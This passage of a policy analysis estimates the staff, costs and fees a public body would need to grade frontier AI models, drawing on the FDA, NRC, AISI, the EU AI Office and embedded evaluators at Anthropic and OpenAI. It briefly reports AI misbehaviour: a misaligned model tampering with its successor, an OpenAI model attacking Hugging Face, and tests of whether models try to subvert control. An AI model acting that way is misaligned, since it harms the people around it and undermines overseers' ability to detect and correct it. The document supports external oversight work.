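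The number of cases depends partly on the rules. A body could classify only major releases and give minor updates a short check. It could also assess companies at fixed intervals, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model. Two assessments a year for each of eight developers would produce 16 cases and require a total staff of 126.

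Replacing several assumptions at once also multiplies their effects. The body would need about 990 people and $346 million if there were nine releases per developer, each assessment took as many hours as an FDA review, six resident inspectors worked at each developer, 70 people developed methods, and the ratio of support staff to specialists matched AISI's. It would need about 100 people and $35 million if there were only five developers, each assessed twice a year, and one support post for every ten specialists.

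The FDA's staffing suggests a total between these extremes. If casework took up 11% of an AI body's staff, as reviews of new applications do in the drug programme, 64 people on casework would mean a total of about 590 staff. Higher pay would raise the cost of any version. Paying the 140 specialists in the first estimate $400,000 each, the FDA's legal maximum, would add about $28 million to the $57 million.

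### Reviewing evidence, running tests or working on site

The body could judge evidence from developers, as the FDA does, run the tests itself, or station inspectors at the companies, as the NRC does. The staff numbers below rest on these assumptions:

- To review evidence, the body spends 3,000 hours on each of 32 releases. It has 30 method developers and no residents, and repeats one round of tests per release.
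- To run the tests, it spends 6,000 hours on each release. It has 60 method developers and runs four rounds of tests, one for each kind of danger.
- To inspect on site, it has six residents at each developer and 30 method developers. It assesses each company twice a year, at 3,000 hours a time, and the developer supplies the computing power.
- To do all three, it spends 6,000 hours on each release, with 60 method developers, six residents per developer and four rounds of tests.

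| Design | Staff | Staff cost | Computing power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review evidence | 110 | $38 million | $3–12 million | $41–50 million |
| Run the tests | 219 | $77 million | $12–46 million | $88–123 million |
| Inspect on site | 128 | $45 million | From the developers | $45 million |
| All three | 275 | $96 million | $12–46 million | $108–142 million |

The computing costs assume $90,000 to $360,000 per round, the range for hacking tests. Tests for other dangers may cost more or less.

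Reviewing evidence is cheapest, but it works badly if the evidence is poor. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument drew on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A government reviewer without its own test results would have been unable to settle the question.

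A review can also be too limited to find many problems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report and described it as relatively lightweight. Such a review may be adequate as a second opinion, but a body making binding decisions would need access to the underlying data.

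Running the tests takes twice as many people as reviewing evidence. The 188 specialists in this design come to about six per model. AISI has just under five per model, if roughly 57 of its people test a dozen models a year. The 6,000 hours are therefore plausible, although AISI's pace is an average that includes its early months, when it was smaller.

On-site inspection can find problems that pre-release tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do harm inside a company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo gives the example of an OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The problem arose long before the final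 version, which is the one outsiders usually test.

But on-site inspectors cannot replace a decision on each model. Two company-wide assessments a year would leave most of Anthropic's nine releases without a new grade. The inspectors would also depend on the developer for computing power. The combined design, with about 275 people, is more realistic for a body that had to issue grades.

### The Institute for Progress estimate for CAISSI

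IFP estimated that a limited version of CAISSI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It listed the center's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, estimated the people, computing power and contracts for each, and checked the results with evaluation organisations.

| Work at an equipped CAISSI | Cost | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
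| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

The remaining $32 million covers support staff, overhead, contracts and computing power. Based on IFP's percentages, the $84 million would pay for about 185 people in all, and the $26 million for about 57.

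The figure of 185 people is close to the first estimate of 163, partly by coincidence, because the two bodies would do different jobs. IFP's center would not assign levels, hear appeals or station anyone at a developer. It would spend money on international standards and on tracking foreign AI, which a classifying body could leave to others. If the equipped center also took on the 64 people for casework and the 16 residents, and its 39 monitoring and evaluation staff could do part of that work, it would have about 233 people and cost about $106 million.

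That is near the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants for CAISSI, which would have no power to assign safety levels. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing that the center could use more money but named no figure. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment.

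IFP's method has several weaknesses. IFP uses one salary, $195,200, for everybody, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior specialists. It assumes that other agencies will share some of the work, for example on chemical and biological weapons. It also expects most tests to last for many years, so that their developers can move on to other work. That seems optimistic. AISI found that the length of hacking task the best models can do doubles every few months, so tests of hacking skill, at least, will need replacing much sooner.

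The limited version's 57 people would barely cover the casework. Under the first estimate, classification alone would take 64 people, before adding any residents, method developers or support staff.

### How the European Union does it

The European Union already has a simple form of external classification. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also give other models that classification. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine their developers.

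The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included people who fund research and promote the use of AI, so only some oversaw frontier models. Its total staff is close to the figure of 110 for a body that reviews evidence. The work is also similar, since CIO Dive reports that the EU's code of practice makes developers responsible for reducing their models' risks and requires technical documentation for officials to review.

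Classifying models by computing power takes very little staff time, since officials mainly check one number. But that number doesn't show whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and every model above the threshold gets the same basic duties. A system with several levels based on what models can do would need the thousands of hours per case that the EU's presumption avoids. The AI Office's size is therefore a poor guide to the staff such a system would need, though its legal powers are a useful example.

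### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Nonprofits and companies already do some of this work inside AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

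The new terms give METR more freedom to publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Anthropic gave up that veto in October and can now require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

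Yet METR stated in its November report that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had begun that study in August, so the older terms may have applied. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers judge the gaps but not the evidence itself.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

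| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
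| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI but uses the company's computing power. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

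Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. Under the interview terms he quoted, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

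By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had limited its access. The restrictions might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. No outside authority could settle the dispute.

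Hiring outside assessors such as METR would probably reduce a public body's own staff only slightly. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two largest programmes already draw on some of the same specialists. It pays well above government rates, so its time would not be cheap. The body would still need its own experts to choose the questions, check the answers and defend the decision on appeal. Outside assessors would help most when several developers release models at once.

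### What each developer would pay

If eight developers shared the $57 million equally, each would pay about $7.1 million a year, about 20% more than the $5.9 million a US reactor pays the NRC. For the combined design, including computing power, each developer's fee would be $13.5 million to $17.8 million.

Anthropic could easily afford either amount. A share of $7.1 million would be about 0.01% of its annualized revenue, and $17.8 million would be about 0.03%, compared with about 1.5% for a reactor. Even the 990-person body would cost each developer only $43 million.

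An equal fee would be much harder on a small developer. For a company with $100 million in revenue, $7.1 million is 7% of sales, and a company that gives its models away may have little revenue. The body could charge by revenue instead. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic alone would raise $68 million, enough to pay all 163 people. But Anthropic would then pay for the grading of its competitors, and the body would lose most of its income if Anthropic's sales fell.

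The FDA's method is a compromise that would raise 20% of the $57 million from applications and 80% from annual fees, so each developer would pay $5.7 million a year plus about $360,000 per release. A low charge per release gives developers little reason to hold back updates or combine them. Small companies could get a waiver, as they can at the FDA.

Fees would also make the body dependent on a few companies. If one of the eight left, each of the others would have to pay a seventh more. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A fee set by law is safer than a contract because the developer can't withdraw it after a bad result, but the industry could still lobby for lower fees. Funding part of the budget by appropriation would reduce that risk.

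### A small team, a full regulator or no classification

METR's autumn study is good evidence that a small team can be enough. With about two and a half people, METR produced an estimate of Anthropic's progress that the company broadly accepts. In another review, METR used private data to question whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A few experts with good access can evidently find things that a large agency without that access would miss.

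A body that assigned safety levels would have to decide every case, while a small team can choose its questions. Repeating METR's effort for four kinds of risk and 32 releases would take 68 people, not counting work on methods or appeals. A small team could advise governments on the most worrying models or classify a few releases a year, but it could not cover the whole industry.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made the case for more than advice, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but the company can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

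A regulator that assigned safety levels could be smaller than the NRC. Even if each of 32 classifications took 22,200 hours, as many as the main year of a reactor design review, the regulator would need about 640 people, less than a quarter of the NRC's 2,802. It would need more if it also had to license developers, investigate incidents and enforce the safeguards. The FDA's experience suggests that such duties can become larger than the reviews.

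Others would leave classification to the companies. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments, and there are reasonable arguments for that approach. Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards for future safety levels were too rigid, and a law would be harder to change than a company policy. A slow review could delay useful models, and a hasty review could give the public false confidence in a dangerous model. An official grade might also weaken a developer's sense of responsibility, since the developer could point to the government's approval after an accident.

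These are good reasons to let the body revise its criteria quickly and to keep developers liable, but weaker reasons to let developers grade themselves. A company under competitive pressure can also be hasty or give false confidence, and outsiders have more trouble finding out. The EU's approach shows that a government can impose duties without detailed levels, but someone still has to judge whether the developer's assessment is good enough.

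### Whether access matters more than staff

The main objection to the staffing estimate is that more people would not have solved the problems evaluators had in 2026. AISI had more than 100 technical staff when it lost access to Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research's six people cannot study parts of training that OpenAI does not show them. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without access, resources and influence on decisions.

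Parliament has had the same problem. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, noting that a committee can study secret material without publishing it.

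A staff of any size would have needed Anthropic's consent to read that report. For a government with limited money, the best first step is therefore probably a legal right to documents, models and computing power. That right might also reduce the hours spent on each case, because a reviewer with the developer's raw data doesn't have to work out the same facts through repeated tests.

But access is of little use without people who can interpret what they find. METR needed experience with surveys to recognize how little it could learn from Anthropic's, and a careful reader to notice the miscounted answer. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's place at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Legal powers would also create work, because developers would have to hand over far more material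 and would have more reason to challenge the conclusions.

Hiring technical staff can also take longer than securing access. A legislature can grant access in a single act, but AISI took almost three years to hire its technical staff, even with more money than CAISI has ever had. If a government waited for new powers before it began hiring, the body could spend its first years with too few people to use them.
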